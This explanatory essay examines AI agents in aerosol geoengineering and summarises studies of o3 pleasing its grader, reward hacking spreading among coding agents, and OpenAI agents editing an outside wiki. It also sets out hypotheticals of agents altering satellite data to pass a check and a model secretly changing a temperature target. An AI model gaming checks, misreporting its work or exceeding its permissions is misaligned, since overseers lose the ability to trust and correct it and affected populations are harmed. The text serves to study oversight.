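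None of the geoengineering cases involved an operator as hard to predict as an AI agent. The founders of Make Sunsets wanted to sell credits and the villagers of Old Massett wanted salmon, so other people could work out roughly what they would do next. Feedback controllers are even more predictable because they follow a rule that anyone can read. An agent built on a language model has no such rule. Its developers train it towards the behaviour they want and test it, but they can't list what it will do in every situation.

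The heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that they knew of no method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

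### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to score each answer. One model might learn to do what its developers intend, and another to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader's scores match the developers' intentions, the two models behave the same way, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

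Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and other documents claiming that the grader rewards one behaviour while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
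2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results.

In its simplest form, the measure is a difference between two rates:

gap = rate of a behaviour when the model believes the grader rewards it − rate when it believes the grader rewards the opposite

The team first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and it correctly identified that authority. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and had to choose between keeping that promise and completing its task.

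| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made the late version honest when it believed that honesty would score well. They did not teach it to be dishonest, because it had broken the promise about as often before the team trained it on any documents. An inspector would see such a model behave well and have no way of knowing whether it would continue to do so after the inspection.

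Later versions of o3 also sided more with the grader, on average, on harmless matters of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues measured an average gap of 33 points in a different model and 86 points in versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. But the o3 versions they studied had not had the safety training that released models get, and they limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested.

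### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined what agents do when they can see one another's work, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by writing code to fit the test, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail. In many experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, often labeled to show whether the automated check had accepted it.

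| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| No other agent's work, but a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

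The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which fits the drop in cheating after an audit. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which fits their copying of rejected cheats. Both explanations probably apply.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one cheater in each network, the share of agents that cheated was 11 per cent in the next round and 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12 per cent. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

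Models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often such outbreaks start in ordinary work.

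### From coding tests to an aerosol programme

Neither result applies directly to a program that only sets injections. The controller that Kravitz and colleagues tested receives three temperature measures and outputs four injection tonnages. It can't form beliefs about a grader or copy a teammate. The agent that Quan and colleagues trained can exploit a badly written reward, and it slightly suppressed natural variability, but it receives only climate maps. Its mistakes would come from the reward formula, the climate model or the instruments.

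The results matter more for the language-model agents that would probably work alongside such a controller. These agents could draft injection plans, write the monitoring reports that governments read, and maintain the controller's software. Maintenance is the most sensitive job, because an agent with permission to edit the code could change the temperature target while fixing something else.

Failures in reporting could be harder to notice. Suppose several agents prepare monthly reports on the aerosol layer, and an automated check accepts a report only if satellite and balloon measurements agree to within 5 per cent. If the satellite's readings drift beyond that margin, no report with unaltered data can pass. One agent adjusts the satellite data until its report passes, and the shared record marks the report as accepted, where the agents responsible for other regions can see it. If they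 behaved like most of those in Vaid's experiments, many would adjust their own data too. Anyone who then used the reports to calibrate the controller would pass the error on to the injections.

The experiments also suggest that the operator should give agents an approved way to report a faulty check and keep rejected work out of the shared record. Using a fresh agent for each task might also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 per cent cheated on the next. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 per cent, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had seen no cheat. Fresh agents would also be less prone to forgetting instructions. OpenAI has found that its models remember instructions less well over long runs, though it reports that training improved this.

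Outsiders sometimes discover misconduct before the developer admits to it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites and the company did not tell the public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. After they published their report in September, OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could reconstruct deleted pages because the wiki kept its own edit history. Agents inside an aerosol programme would work mostly on the operator's computers, where nobody else would keep a record of their actions unless the rules required it.

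### Democratic objections and the case for automation

An AI that followed its instructions perfectly could still be a bad way to govern the climate. Machen and Pearce expect three problems when governments use AI in climate policy. All three would also arise in geoengineering, though Machen and Pearce were not writing about it.

AI systems could narrow the range of options before politicians see it. They look for the best solution to a stated objective, but there is often no single best solution when people disagree about values. Somebody has to weight the objectives, and the public rarely sees the weights. Knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, such as a farming community's experience of its land, tends to be left out. Machen and Pearce also point to criticism that existing climate models treat flood risk unevenly across racial lines, and an AI built on those models could inherit the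 bias.

AI might reduce the number of people who can contribute to policymaking. Machen and Pearce have seen computer models shift influence over policy from ecologists and atmospheric physicists to statisticians and software engineers. They expect AI to increase this shift and to concentrate power in the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are. A chatbot can answer people's questions about climate science without giving them any say in policy decisions.

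Accountability could weaken too, because responsibility is split among developers, operators and the software. Machen and Pearce contrast AI with emergency powers. When a government declares an emergency, people know who has taken extra powers, which are supposed to end. AI can take over decisions gradually, as part of ordinary administration, with nobody clearly in charge and no date for handing them back.

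These predictions are based on experience in other fields, not on measurements, and some of the problems they describe have remedies. Ministers could require an AI adviser to present several programmes that favour different regions and to show who loses under each. AI might also widen participation if a small country's negotiators could use it to question a rival's model. Machen and Pearce themselves are uncertain how chatbots affect the diversity of expert advice.

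Accountability is harder to establish when people can't easily tell whether a system harmed them. In 2020 the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of Covid and used a statistical model to calculate grades. Students could compare their grades with what teachers had expected. They protested, and the government reversed the decision. A farmer whose rains failed under an AI-run programme, by contrast, might wait decades for evidence that the programme was responsible.

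The main arguments for automation are speed and consistency. A controller can correct errors sooner because it does not have to wait for governments to approve each adjustment. It also responds to a warm year in the same way whether or not an election is close. Inspectors can run a copy on old data to see what it would have done, which they can't do with a government. Machen and Pearce accept that AI could make climate governance more efficient and help expose illegal logging and pollution.

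This is a good argument for a simple controller that anyone can inspect. It is much weaker for language-model agents, whose conduct in Vaid's experiments could depend on a single label in a shared file. Speed is a poor reason to let an AI act without approval, because even monthly adjustments leave people days to check each order. Requiring human approval can leave an AI's plans unused, as in the contrail trial, where dispatchers passed over most of them. But an aerosol layer changes little in a few days, so officials who doubted an order could hold it back while they investigated.

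### What the current AI laws would cover

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses. Under critical infrastructure, the list covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not cover aerosol programmes. The European Commission can add uses within the listed areas, so it could add aerosol injection, but whether the programme's controller counts as a safety component would still be open to argument. The introduction to the 2024 text describes such components as parts that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, and an automated programme could not function as designed without its controller. The Act's formal definition is wider and includes a part whose failure would endanger people, which fits a controller better.

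If the system were on the list, its operator would have to assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for a period suited to its purpose, with a minimum of six months. The programme's effect on rainfall may take decades to establish, so an operator that kept logs only for the minimum period would destroy the evidence long before anyone needed it. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an air force that ran the injections might not be covered at all.

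An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Nobody could build a fleet for aerosols by then, so for aerosols the delay matters less than the gap in the list.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that develop the largest general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An injection controller would fall far below that. Quan and colleagues estimated that training their agent in a state-of-the-art climate model might take two months on 2,000 processors. Even at a trillion operations a second for each processor, which is generous, the total would be:

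2,000 × 5.2 million seconds × 10¹² ≈ 10²² operations

That is a ten-thousandth of the threshold, and most of it would go into simulating the climate. A controller is also not a general-purpose model, so the law would not cover it, whatever its size.

SB 53 could well cover the developer of a language model used in the programme. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Such a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An AI that followed its instructions and gradually dried out a region would do none of these, and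 a drought lasting years is hard to call a single incident. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, one of the few bodies that could sustain a large programme.

SB 53's reporting rules come closest to covering the conduct OpenAI described. Developers must tell the state, normally within 15 days, if a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, provided this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The clause covers only deception of the developer, so it would not apply if an agent deceived the ministry running an aerosol programme.

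New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers, requiring them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Faster reporting may not help, because a developer might not know what its model is doing inside somebody else's climate programme.

### A proposed ban and a proposed compact

Two proposals from this autumn go further. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI. Their bill, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a British bill has a similar aim. Separately, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI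 when Britain chairs the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it, including human control and independent checks.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A bill before the US Congress | An aim, with no agreed text |
| Scope | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a banned system | Mainly developers |
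| Threshold | Human-level ability across many tasks, the ability to disempower humanity, or any one "precursor" trait | None stated |
| Verification | A federal agency reviews plans, monitors systems and approves deployment | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" | None stated |

The bill's threshold for precursor traits is very low. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these traits include a system's capacity to deceive people and its capacity to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that the bill covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the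 sponsors have attributed to existing models. On that reading, the bill would ban the language models most likely to plan or maintain an aerosol programme.

The ban would almost certainly not cover the injection controller. A controller that retuned its own gains would be modifying its functions in an everyday sense, but nobody could seriously argue that this might lead to superintelligence. So a government could obey the ban and still let a small program with a badly chosen target control the world's temperature.

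*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance of getting through a Republican Congress that has struggled to pass much milder rules.

The compact's first guardrail is that AI should do what "we" want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This fits an aerosol programme better than any capability threshold, because it would apply to a simple controller as well as to a superintelligence. But if countries want different amounts of cooling, there is no single "we" for the AI to obey. Stepping in would also require more than switching off the AI, because someone must keep the aircraft flying.

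The AI Security Institute has promised details of new international standards before this year's G20 meeting in Miami, and the standards may supply the missing threshold. They probably would not be binding. Support for the G20's existing AI objectives is voluntary, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. An agreement without the United States would leave out many of the leading AI developers and one of the two countries best able to sustain a large aerosol programme.

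Suppose a national agency runs a small controller and uses a commercial language model to maintain the software. While fixing an error, the model lowers the temperature target by half a degree and omits this from its report. Over the following years, the programme's sulphur dioxide emissions rise until it is releasing about 5 million extra tonnes a year. The controller is too small to be covered by the Californian law, and the company that built the language model may never learn of the change. The European list does not include aerosols. The treaty on environmental modification covers only hostile use, and the American form for reporting weather modification has no question about software that sets a target.

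Legislators and climate negotiators could each leave the operator of an AI-run aerosol programme to the other, because legislators may assume that climate rules will deal with the aircraft and negotiators may assume that AI laws will deal with the software. A permit for such a programme should therefore name one body that is responsible for the injections, the controller and every AI agent with access to either. That body should have to report any deception or unauthorised change to the affected governments, whoever built the model.
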